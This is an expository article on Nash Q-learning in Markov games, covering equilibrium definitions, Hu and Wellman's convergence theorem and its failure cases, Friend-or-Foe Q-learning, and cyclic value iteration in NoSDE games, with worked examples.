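# Nash Q-learning and its finite-sample guarantees, from tables to linear function approximation

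## What does a learner in a Markov game try to find, and how is success measured?

Nash Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method for games in which several players act at once and their actions change a shared environment. The program learns from trial and reward, without being given a description of the environment. For each player, it keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward that follows each combination of actions. In every situation, it treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game and finds a Nash equilibrium of that game, a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) presented the method as an extension of Q-learning, the standard algorithm for a single learner. Since about 2020, researchers have added finite-sample guarantees, which are upper limits on how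 many plays of the game the program needs before its strategies come close to an equilibrium.

### The Markov game

A Markov game, which game theorists usually call a stochastic game, has $n$ players and $S$ states. In each state $s$, the players act simultaneously, with player $i$ choosing one of $A_i$ actions. Their choices form a joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, one of $A_1\times\dots\times A_n$ possible combinations. The state and joint action determine each player's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, while general-sum games have no such restriction. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual setting of reinforcement learning.

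Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) calls it the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version, two players have opposed interests and play has a positive chance of ending at every step, which keeps the expected total reward finite. Kalogiannis shows in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (2021) that if play stops with probability at least $q$ at each step and no single reward exceeds $M$ in size, the expected total is at most $M+(1-q)M+(1-q)^2M+\dots=M/q$.

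Most modern papers replace the stopping chance with one of two forms. In the discounted infinite-horizon form, play never ends and player $i$ maximises the expected value of $\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so distant rewards count for little. In the episodic form, play consists of $K$ episodes, each of which starts from a fixed state $s_1$ and lasts $H$ steps (the horizon). Rewards and transition probabilities may vary with the step $h$. Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so no player can collect more than $H$ in an episode.

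Hu and Wellman's algorithm and related algorithms from the same period use the discounted form. So does *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022), which studies how hard equilibria are to compute. The finite-sample bounds use the episodic form, where experience is naturally counted in episodes. Most of the formulas below follow the definitions in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which are typical for the episodic form.

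### Why "take the maximum" fails

Single-agent Q-learning stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, having received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, the learner moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big).$$

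The maximum stands for the value of the next state, because the learner alone acts there and will choose the best action. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks $\alpha$ at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the optimal values.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify two things that go wrong when several players each run this rule. One is that $Q(s,a_i)$ depends only on the player's own action, although the reward and the next state depend on everyone's. This has an easy repair: let each player's Q-function take the whole joint action as its argument. The other problem is the maximum itself, and here there is no such repair. Suppose that play arrives in a state where two players have these Q-values, with player 1's listed first:

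| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays L** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays R** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Player 1's largest entry is 2, when both play L, and player 2's is 2, when both play R. If each player values the state at its own maximum, the two values total 4, but no joint action gives the pair more than 3. At least one player therefore overestimates the state's value, and the error spreads to the values of all states that lead to that state.

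A table like this one is a stage game, the one-shot game at a given state whose payoffs are the players' current Q-values. The learner must replace the maximum with a rule that turns a stage game into one number per player. Minimax-Q, an algorithm for zero-sum games, uses the most a player can guarantee against the worst-case opponent. Nash Q-learning uses the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

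### Policies and their values

A policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$ a probability distribution over actions for each state and step. If the players randomise independently, their joint policy is a product, $\pi=\pi_1\times\dots\times\pi_n$. A correlated policy may use any distribution over joint actions, such as one generated by a shared coin toss. The symbol $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$.

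The value function $V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in $s$, when all players follow $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the players take joint action $a$ at step $h$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a)=r_{i,h}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s'),$$

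$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a),\qquad V^{\pi}_{i,H+1}(s)=0.$$

One pass from the last step back to the first solves these equations. The discounted version drops the index $h$ and multiplies the sum over next states by $\gamma$. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, shows that the resulting system of linear equations has exactly one solution. Computing the value of a given joint policy therefore involves no game theory.

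Farina describes how to find equilibrium policies in the episodic form by backward induction. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game in the immediate rewards. The procedure solves each of these games for a Nash equilibrium and records what each player gets. At the step before, it adds the expected recorded values to the immediate rewards, solves the resulting stage games, and continues back to the first step. The result is an equilibrium of the whole game in policies that depend only on the state and the step. They depend on the step because good play usually changes as time runs out. In the discounted form, Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that an equilibrium exists in stationary policies, which depend on the state alone.

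### Best responses and equilibria

If every player except $i$ follows a fixed policy, the others become part of player $i$'s environment. Averaging over their actions gives rewards and transition probabilities that depend on no action other than $a_i$, so player $i$ faces an ordinary MDP. The optimal policy in this MDP is player $i$'s best response, and its value is written $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,h}(s)$. Maximizing over $a_i$ is valid again here, but only because the other players don't react.

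A product policy is a Nash equilibrium if every player is already playing a best response, so that $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s_1)=V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s_1)$ for all $i$. Two weaker notions allow correlated play. They are easiest to write for a one-shot game with payoffs $u_i(a)$. A distribution $\pi$ over joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

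$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,u_i(a)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

Suppose a mediator draws a joint action from $\pi$ and privately tells each player their part. In a CCE, no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium (CE) also requires that no player gain by deviating after hearing it. The inequality must then hold with $a_i'$ replaced by $\varphi(a_i)$, for every rule $\varphi$ that maps recommended actions to actions played. In a Markov game, such a rule can differ by state and step.

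Every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE, so all three exist whenever a Nash equilibrium does. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player independently follows their own marginal distribution from a CCE, the result is a Nash equilibrium. This does not hold in general with more players or general-sum payoffs.

### The two-by-two game solved

The stage game above is small enough to solve by hand. Let player 1 play L with probability $x$ and player 2 play L with probability $y$.

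Player 1 earns $2y$ from L and $1-y$ from R, and so prefers L when $y>1/3$ and R when $y<1/3$. Player 2 earns $x$ from L and $2(1-x)$ from R, and prefers L when $x>2/3$ and R when $x<2/3$. If player 1 plays L for certain, player 2's best reply is L, to which L is in turn the best reply. The same reasoning makes R for both players an equilibrium. If player 1 randomises, L and R must be equally good, which forces $y=1/3$. Player 2 is then randomising too, which forces $x=2/3$. There are no other cases, so the game has three Nash equilibria:

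| Equilibrium | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both play L | 2 | 1 |
| Both play R | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 plays L with probability 2/3, player 2 with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the players choose different actions with probability 5/9 and then earn nothing. Both would do better in either of the other two equilibria. If they instead toss a public coin and both play L on heads and R on tails, each earns 3/2 on average, and no Nash equilibrium of the game gives those payoffs. This is a correlated equilibrium because each player knows from the coin what the other will play and does best by playing the same action.

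The state's value to player 1 could therefore be 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium, and this affects decisions in other states. If player 1 can take a sure 1.5 instead of moving to this state, moving is better only if both players will play L there. In zero-sum games, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, so each state has a single value. Shapley used this to compute the values by repeated backups, each of which shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, note that general-sum games have no counterpart of this iteration because their value is not unique. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) points out that different equilibria may have different values even when all players receive identical rewards.

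### Measuring success

Since there may be many equilibria, the finite-sample literature does not require the learner to find a particular one. It measures how far a policy is from being an equilibrium at all. The best-response gap of a product policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{i}\big(V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s_1)-V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s_1)\big),$$

the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone. It is never negative and equals zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, then $\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

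In the two-by-two game, suppose player 1 plays L and player 2 plays R, each hoping for their favourite outcome. Both earn 0, and either could earn 1 by switching alone, so the gap is 1 even though each strategy belongs to some equilibrium. If both toss fair coins instead, each earns 3/4 and could earn 1 by deviating, so the gap is 1/4. Both still earn more than the 2/3 they would get in the exact mixed equilibrium. The gap measures stability, and a policy with a small gap can still give every player a low payoff.

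Definitions differ slightly between papers. For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues add the two players' possible gains instead of taking the larger, which changes the result by at most a factor of 2. Deng and colleagues require that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from any starting state. The episodic definition applies only at $s_1$, so it allows bad play in states that the players never reach.

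Nash regret adds up the gaps of the policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ that the learner actually plays:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^k).$$

Since no gap exceeds $H$, regret is never more than $HK$, and a regret bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than $K$. Sample complexity is the number of episodes after which the learner can output an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with high probability. A regret bound yields a sample-complexity bound. If regret is at most $C\sqrt{K}$, the average gap is at most $C/\sqrt{K}$, so after $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes at least one of the policies has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. A sample-complexity bound does not yield a regret bound, because a learner may explore with terrible policies and still output a good one. Liu and colleagues criticize the episodic version of Nash Q-learning for this reason.

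Both measures assume that one algorithm sets every player's policy during learning. Some older work uses "regret" to mean a single learner's shortfall against an opponent it does not control. Liu and colleagues point out that guarantees on this kind of regret do not yield a Nash equilibrium.

Shoham and colleagues object to equilibrium as the goal because a Nash equilibrium does not tell a player what to do before play has settled, and because when there are several equilibria, the players need some outside device to agree on one. Central control during learning provides that device, but it does not help a player who later meets opponents trained on a different equilibrium, as the mismatched pair above shows.

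Papers usually state their bounds with the symbol $\tilde{O}$, which hides constant factors and logarithms. In practice it often hides more. For two-player zero-sum games, the best bound of Liu and colleagues is $\tilde{O}(H^3SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. Their full theorem requires, up to a constant,

$$K\;\ge\;\frac{H^3SA_1A_2\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^3S^2A_1A_2\,\iota^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad \iota=\log\frac{SA_1A_2HK}{\delta},$$

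where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The short form leaves out the term with $S^2$, which is the smaller of the two only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(S\iota)$. With 100 states and a logarithm of about 50, that means an accuracy finer than 1/5,000.

Sample complexity also does not measure computing time. An algorithm that needs few episodes may still have to solve a stage game at every state and step, and no fast general method is known for solving such games.

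Tabular methods store a separate estimate for every combination of state and joint action, which is practical only when there are few combinations. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

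## How does the original Nash Q-learning algorithm work, and when does it converge?

Nash Q-learning extends minimax-Q, which Littman introduced for zero-sum games in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), to general-sum games. The convergence proof was harder to extend than the algorithm.

### Minimax-Q

A minimax-Q learner needs only one table, $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$, because in a two-player zero-sum game the opponent's values are the same numbers with the sign reversed. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner shifts the entry for the joint action just played towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, where

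$$V(s')=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\,Q(s',a_1,a_2).$$

A linear program computes this value by finding the largest number $v$ such that some distribution $\pi_1$ earns at least $v$ on average against every opposing action. In rock-paper-scissors, $v=0$, and the learner achieves it by playing each action with probability 1/3. The learner has to randomize here because an opponent who knows a fixed choice can beat it every time.

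Littman tested the algorithm on a small version of soccer. Two players on a 4×5 grid choose among five actions (four directions and standing still), and the moves take effect in random order. A player carrying the ball loses it by trying to enter the other player's square. A defender can therefore block any predictable attack forever by standing in its way.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. The ordinary Q-learner's Q-values did not depend on the opponent's action. One policy of each kind learned against a random player and the other against a copy of itself. Each policy then faced the random player, a hand-written deterministic policy, and a "challenger", a Q-learner trained to beat that policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

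| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-written policy | Against own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Both Q-learning policies were deterministic, and neither scored against its challenger. One of them had the best record against the hand-written policy, but Littman attributes this to luck because its defence happened to suit that opponent. An optimal minimax policy should break even against any challenger in this symmetric game. The minimax-Q policies fell short of 50%, so a million steps had not been enough for them to converge. Shoham and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Littman and Szepesvári that minimax-Q converges in the limit in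 every zero-sum game, provided that the learner keeps exploring and lowers its learning rate suitably.

### The Nash update

Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to general-sum games and announced a proof that it converges to a Nash equilibrium under specified conditions. They recommended it mainly for games with a unique equilibrium and said other games would need additional learning techniques.

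The proof rested on a lemma that each update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of tables closer together by a constant factor. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling (2000) gave a counterexample to the lemma, located the flaw in its proof, and proposed stronger assumptions under which it holds. Hu and Wellman's 2003 journal article restated the theorem with a stricter condition, and according to Shoham and colleagues, this settled the dispute.

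In the 2003 version, each player runs a separate copy of the algorithm. A learner starts with a table $Q_j(s,a)$ for every player $j$, including itself, and fills them all with zeros. At each step, the learner observes the joint action $a$, the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of all players, and the next state $s'$. It then finds a Nash equilibrium $(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ of the stage game that its tables define at $s'$, for instance with the Lemke–Howson algorithm if there are two players. The equilibrium payoff of player $j$ is

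$$\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')=\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'_1)\cdots\pi_n(a'_n)\,Q_j(s',a'),$$

and the learner updates one entry in every player's table:

$$Q_j(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_j(s,a)+\alpha_t\big(r_j+\gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')\big),\qquad j=1,\dots,n.$$

The same experience can produce different updates, depending on which equilibrium the stage solver (the subroutine that finds an equilibrium) returns. Suppose that two players receive rewards of 0 and 1 and arrive in the state with the two-by-two stage game from the background section. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha_t=0.5$, and let both players' entries for the joint action just played be 1. If the solver returns the equilibrium in which both play L, with payoffs 2 and 1, the targets are $0+0.9\cdot 2=1.8$ and $1+0.9\cdot 1=1.9$, and the entries become 1.4 and 1.45. If it returns the equilibrium in which both play R, the entries become 0.95 and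 1.9.

A minimax-Q learner can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own payoffs, but a player in a general-sum game cannot infer the other players' rewards this way. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* assumes that players cannot observe each other's payoff functions and must learn about them during play. Nash Q-learning does this by applying the Q-learning update to the other players' rewards, so the learner must observe those rewards at every step. This is a demanding requirement. For example, a firm can usually see a competitor's prices but not the competitor's profit on each sale.

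A learner stores $n\,S\,A_1\cdots A_n$ numbers. This total grows linearly with the number of states but exponentially with the number of players. With ten players who have four actions each, a single state has 1,048,576 joint actions, so the learner's ten tables need about 10.5 million entries per state. If every player runs the algorithm, each stores this much. Their copies stay identical only if all learners start with the same tables, see the same data and select the same equilibrium whenever there are several.

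### What the theorem assumes

The convergence theorem of 2003 has three assumptions. Two of them come from single-agent Q-learning:

1. Play visits every state and tries every joint action there infinitely often.
2. The learning rates for each entry lie between 0 and 1, and they have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Only the entry for the current state and joint action changes.

An infinite sum of learning rates lets the table entries move any distance from a bad starting point, and a finite sum of squared rates makes random fluctuations die out. A rate of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of visits to the entry, satisfies both conditions. Littman's soccer experiment did not strictly satisfy the first, because it multiplied the rate by 0.9999954 at every step, which makes the sum finite.

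The remaining assumption is about the stage games and needs two definitions. In these definitions, $Q_i(\sigma)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff when the players independently follow the strategies $\sigma=(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$.

- A *global optimal point* is a $\sigma$ that gives every player their highest payoff in the whole game: $Q_i(\sigma)\ge Q_i(\sigma')$ for every player $i$ and all strategies $\sigma'$.
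- A *saddle point* is a Nash equilibrium in which no player loses if the others deviate: $Q_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})\le Q_i(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and all $\sigma'_{-i}$.

Every global optimal point is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who already has the highest possible payoff cannot gain by deviating. The assumption then reads:

3. Either every stage game that arises during learning, at every state and time, has a global optimal point and the learner uses its payoffs in the update, or every such stage game has a saddle point and the learner uses the payoffs of that.

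Under these assumptions, the tables converge with probability 1 to $Q^*$, the Q-functions of a Nash equilibrium of the whole Markov game. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no bound on how many steps this takes.

Two classes of games fit the third assumption. If all players receive identical rewards, their tables start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal, and the joint action with the largest entry is a global optimal point. The stage solver must still pick this equilibrium over any inferior one. In a two-player zero-sum game, the tables stay exact negatives of each other, and the minimax strategies form a saddle point.

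Outside these classes, Shoham and colleagues find that a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy the assumption, and they found few natural examples beyond zero-sum and identical-interest games. The assumption applies to all the intermediate tables as well as the true game, so it is nearly impossible to check in advance. Small errors are enough to break the global-optimum version. Suppose two joint actions are each worth 10 to both players, but the current estimates for players 1 and 2 are 10.1 and 9.9 for one action and 9.9 and 10.1 for the other. No joint action is then best for both players, although both actions are global optima in the exact game.

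### Where the proof uses the assumption

The argument compares two sets of tables, $Q$ and $Q'$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between corresponding entries, over all players, states and joint actions. Both targets include the same reward, so they differ by at most $\gamma$ times the difference between the equilibrium payoffs. If these payoffs differ by no more than $\delta$, each update shrinks the distance by the factor $\gamma$, as the lemma claims.

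In single-agent Q-learning this is immediate, since changing every entry by at most $\delta$ cannot change the largest entry by more than $\delta$. For equilibrium payoffs, it takes a proof. Let $\sigma$ be the equilibrium that the solver returns for $Q$ in some state, let $\sigma'$ be the one for $Q'$, and suppose that $Q_i(\sigma)\ge Q'_i(\sigma')$. (If not, exchange the two.)

If both are global optimal points, then $\sigma'$ pays player $i$ at least as much as $\sigma$ does under the tables $Q'$. Therefore

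$$Q_i(\sigma)-Q'_i(\sigma')\;\le\;Q_i(\sigma)-Q'_i(\sigma)\;\le\;\delta.$$

The last step holds because both terms now average over the same joint actions with the same probabilities, and corresponding entries differ by at most $\delta$.

If both are saddle points, the proof goes through the mixed pair $(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})$, in which player $i$ follows one equilibrium and everyone else the other:

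$$Q_i(\sigma)-Q'_i(\sigma')\;\le\;Q_i(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})-Q'_i(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})\;\le\;\delta.$$

The left-hand inequality follows from two facts. Since $\sigma'$ is a Nash equilibrium of $Q'$, player $i$ cannot gain by switching to $\sigma_i$, so $Q'_i(\sigma')\ge Q'_i(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})$. Since $\sigma$ is a saddle point of $Q$, player $i$ does not lose when the others switch to $\sigma'_{-i}$, so $Q_i(\sigma)\le Q_i(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})$.

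An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees only that player $i$ cannot gain by deviating alone. It does not bound player $i$'s payoff when the other players change their strategies, and without such a bound the chain of inequalities does not hold.

The same calculation shows why the theorem requires one kind of equilibrium throughout. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Stag for both is a global optimal point. Hare for both is a saddle point, because neither hunter loses anything if the other switches. If the solver returns stag for one set of tables and hare for an almost identical set, each hunter's payoff differs by about 1 although $\delta$ is close to 0. The update is then not a contraction, even though every stage game has an equilibrium of a kind the theorem allows.

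Once the update is a contraction, a standard theorem on averaging noisy targets completes the proof. The theorem uses the contraction with $Q' = Q^*$, the limit, so the stage games of $Q^*$ must also have the required property. The expected update leaves $Q^*$ unchanged, so the equilibria of its stage games form an equilibrium of the whole Markov game. This partly answers an objection from Shoham and colleagues, who ask why an equilibrium of a single stage game should matter to someone playing a longer game. It matters at $Q^*$ because the entries correctly account for future rewards. Before convergence, the learner solves stage games whose payoffs are still wrong, so the solutions need not be good play.

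### The two-by-two game fails the test

The two-by-two game has no global optimal point, because that would have to give each player 2, and no pair of strategies does. It also has no saddle point, because player 2 can lower player 1's payoff by deviating from any of the equilibria. If both play L and player 2 switches to R, player 1's payoff drops from 2 to 0. If both play R and player 2 switches to L, it drops from 1 to 0. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1's expected payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if player 2 switches to R for certain.

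The theorem therefore does not cover a Markov game that produces this stage game even once during learning. The tables may still converge, because the theorem's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, if the solver always returns the equilibrium in which both play L, small changes in the tables cause only small changes in the payoffs as long as that equilibrium exists. But if the solver switches between equilibria, as it may when estimates fluctuate, player 1's payoff jumps between 2 and 1, which may prevent convergence. In some other Markov games, no method that relies on Q-values alone can find an equilibrium.

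### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the two halves of the third assumption into separate update rules. Shoham and colleagues regard them as two algorithms for two classes of games. With two players, player 1 computes the value of the next state as follows:

$$\text{Friend: } V_1(s)=\max_{a_1,a_2}Q_1(s,a_1,a_2),$$

$$\text{Foe: } V_1(s)=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2).$$

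Friend-Q assumes the other player will help reach player 1's favourite outcome. This is correct when there is a global optimal point, because both players then favour the same outcome. Foe-Q is minimax-Q applied to player 1's own payoffs. At a saddle point, player 1's strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff whatever the other player does, and the other player's strategy prevents player 1 from getting more. The equilibrium payoff therefore equals the minimax value, even if the game is not zero-sum.

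Neither rule uses $Q_2$. A learner needs just one table, does not have to observe anyone else's rewards, and never has to choose among equilibria. Both rules also satisfy the $\delta$ bound for every possible table, so under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates their values converge in every general-sum game. What they converge to is another matter. In the two-by-two game, two Friend-Q learners each value the state at 2. Player 1 plays L, player 2 plays R, and both get nothing. Two Foe-Q learners each value it at 2/3. Player 1 plays L with probability 1/3 and player 2 with probability 2/3, and either could raise their payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by deviating. Convergence of the values is thus easy to secure if one gives up the equilibrium. (Correlated Q-learning, another variant, keeps an equilibrium in the update but uses a correlated one.)

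### The grid-game experiments

Hu and Wellman also examined what happens when the third assumption fails. They published early results in *Experimental Results on Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2000), and their 2003 article reported on two games, each with two players on a 3×3 grid. The players start in the two bottom corners and move up, down, left or right at the same time. The game ends when either player reaches their goal, which earns that player 100. If both arrive together, each earns 100. If both try to enter the same non-goal cell, they bounce back and lose 1 each. All other moves earn 0, and the discount factor is 0.99.

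In one game, each player's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite their start. There are 57 possible pairs of positions before the game ends and 16 joint actions, so each learner's two tables hold 1,824 entries in total. The shortest route takes four moves, so it is worth $0.99^3\cdot 100\approx 97.0$ at the start. If both players begin by moving along the bottom row, they collide in the middle, and the value to each is $-1+0.99\cdot 97.0\approx 95.1$. The other three combinations of sensible opening moves are worth 97.0 to both. Several pairs of routes are therefore equilibria, but they all have the same values, so the game has a unique equilibrium Q-function.

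In the other game, the players share a goal in the middle of the top row, and an attempt to move up from either bottom corner fails half the time. The route through the bottom middle cell is safe, but only one player can take it at once. Whoever takes it arrives in three moves, worth $0.99^2\cdot 100\approx 98.0$. The other player must try the barrier and arrives in time only if the first attempt succeeds, which is worth about 49.0. Hu and Wellman count three equilibrium Q-functions in this game. Solving the start state from the rules gives these values:

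| Opening moves | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes the middle, player 2 tries the barrier | 98.0 | 49.0 |
| Player 1 tries the barrier, player 2 takes the middle | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| Each heads for the middle with probability of about 0.97 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

This is the conflict of the two-by-two game again, inside a longer game.

Hu and Wellman found that stage games in both environments violated the third assumption during learning. In the shared-goal game, more data does not remove the violation. None of the three equilibria is a global optimal point, because no outcome gives both players 98.0 from the start. None is a saddle point either, because each leaves at least one player worse off if the other heads for the middle more often. Even the game with separate goals has states without a global optimal point. For example, if player 1 is one move from their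 goal and player 2 is two moves from theirs, player 1 wins at once and player 2 gets nothing, although player 2 could have won if player 1 had stepped back.

Learning still converged consistently in the game with separate goals, but it sometimes failed to converge in the shared-goal game. The theorem's assumption does not explain the difference, because both games violated it. The number of equilibrium Q-functions is a more plausible explanation, though two small games cannot establish a general rule.

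In the shared-goal game, learners can do badly if they select different equilibria. Suppose that each learner's solver selects the equilibrium in which that learner takes the middle, and that each learner's own copy of the tables converges accordingly. Both players then expect 98.0, but they both head for the middle and collide at every step. Each player's discounted total is $-1/(1-0.99)=-100$.

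Hu and Wellman also compared Nash Q-learning with single-agent Q-learning, measuring performance after the players had finished learning. In both games, two Nash Q-learners were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than two single-agent learners. Both players also did better when just one of them used Nash Q-learning than when neither did. The comparison somewhat favours Nash Q-learning, because a Nash Q-learner sees the other player's actions and rewards, which the single-agent learner ignores. Performance improved further in Hu and Wellman's online version, in which a player increasingly uses what it has learned while it continues to explore.

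## Why do the Q-values fail to converge in general, and why do later guarantees not need them to?

Hu and Wellman's convergence theorem left open whether a better update rule could avoid its assumption about the stage games. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that no rule that derives the policy from Q-values alone can do this for stationary equilibria. The paper studied value iteration, which makes the same kind of update as Q-learning but uses the exact rewards and transition probabilities and updates every table entry at once, so noise and poor exploration do not cause the failure.

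### Two games with the same Q-values

The example has two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The acting player chooses either "keep", which leaves the game in its current state, or "send", which moves it to the other state.

| Choice | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps in state 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends from state 1 | 0 | 3 |
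| Player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends from state 2 | 0 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 earns 9 by sending and only 4 by keeping forever. If player 1 always sends, player 2 earns about 5.1 by always sending back and 4 by keeping. But once player 2 sends, player 1 earns nothing from sending and prefers to keep, and then player 2 prefers to keep too, which brings the argument back to its start. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty") and prove that each has exactly one stationary equilibrium, which must involve randomizing. Here, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. The equilibrium Q-values are:

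| Choice | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps in state 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends from state 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps in state 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends from state 2 | 3 | 4 |

In each state, the player who moves is indifferent between the two actions, so the Q-values are consistent with any mixture of them. Player 2's probability $p$ of sending is instead determined by player 1's indifference in state 1. State 2 is worth $3p+7(1-p)=7-4p$ to player 1, so sending from state 1 is worth $0+\tfrac34(7-4p)$. This equals 4, the value of player 1's other action, only if $p=5/12$. The calculation uses player 1's immediate reward for sending, which is 0 and which the Q-table does not record separately.

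*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) used this to build a family of games. It added the same number $x$ to player 1's reward for sending from state 1 and to player 1's reward when player 2 keeps. For any $x$ between −1 and 7/4, all eight Q-values stay the same, but $p$ becomes $5/12+x/3$. With $x=1$, player 2 must send with probability 3/4. If player 2 still sent with probability 5/12, player 1 could earn about 7.0 by always sending, compared with 4 by keeping.

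So even a learner with correct Q-values cannot tell which of these games it is in, or how to play. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing state values as well might avoid the problem, but they did not pursue this.

### Value iteration runs in a cycle

When only one player has a choice, every Nash equilibrium of the stage game has that player take the better action. Value iteration therefore produces a deterministic policy in each round, except when there is an exact tie. If the values settled on such a policy, it would be a deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the example has none. Starting from zeros, the rounds from the second onwards repeat five policies, and the values approach the following cycle:

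| Round | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | State 1's value to player 1 | State 2's value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 12, … | send | keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| 3, 8, 13, … | send | send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 4, 9, 14, … | keep | send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| 5, 10, 15, … | keep | keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| 6, 11, 16, … | keep | keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |

In the stationary equilibrium, both of these values are 4, so the iteration never comes near it.

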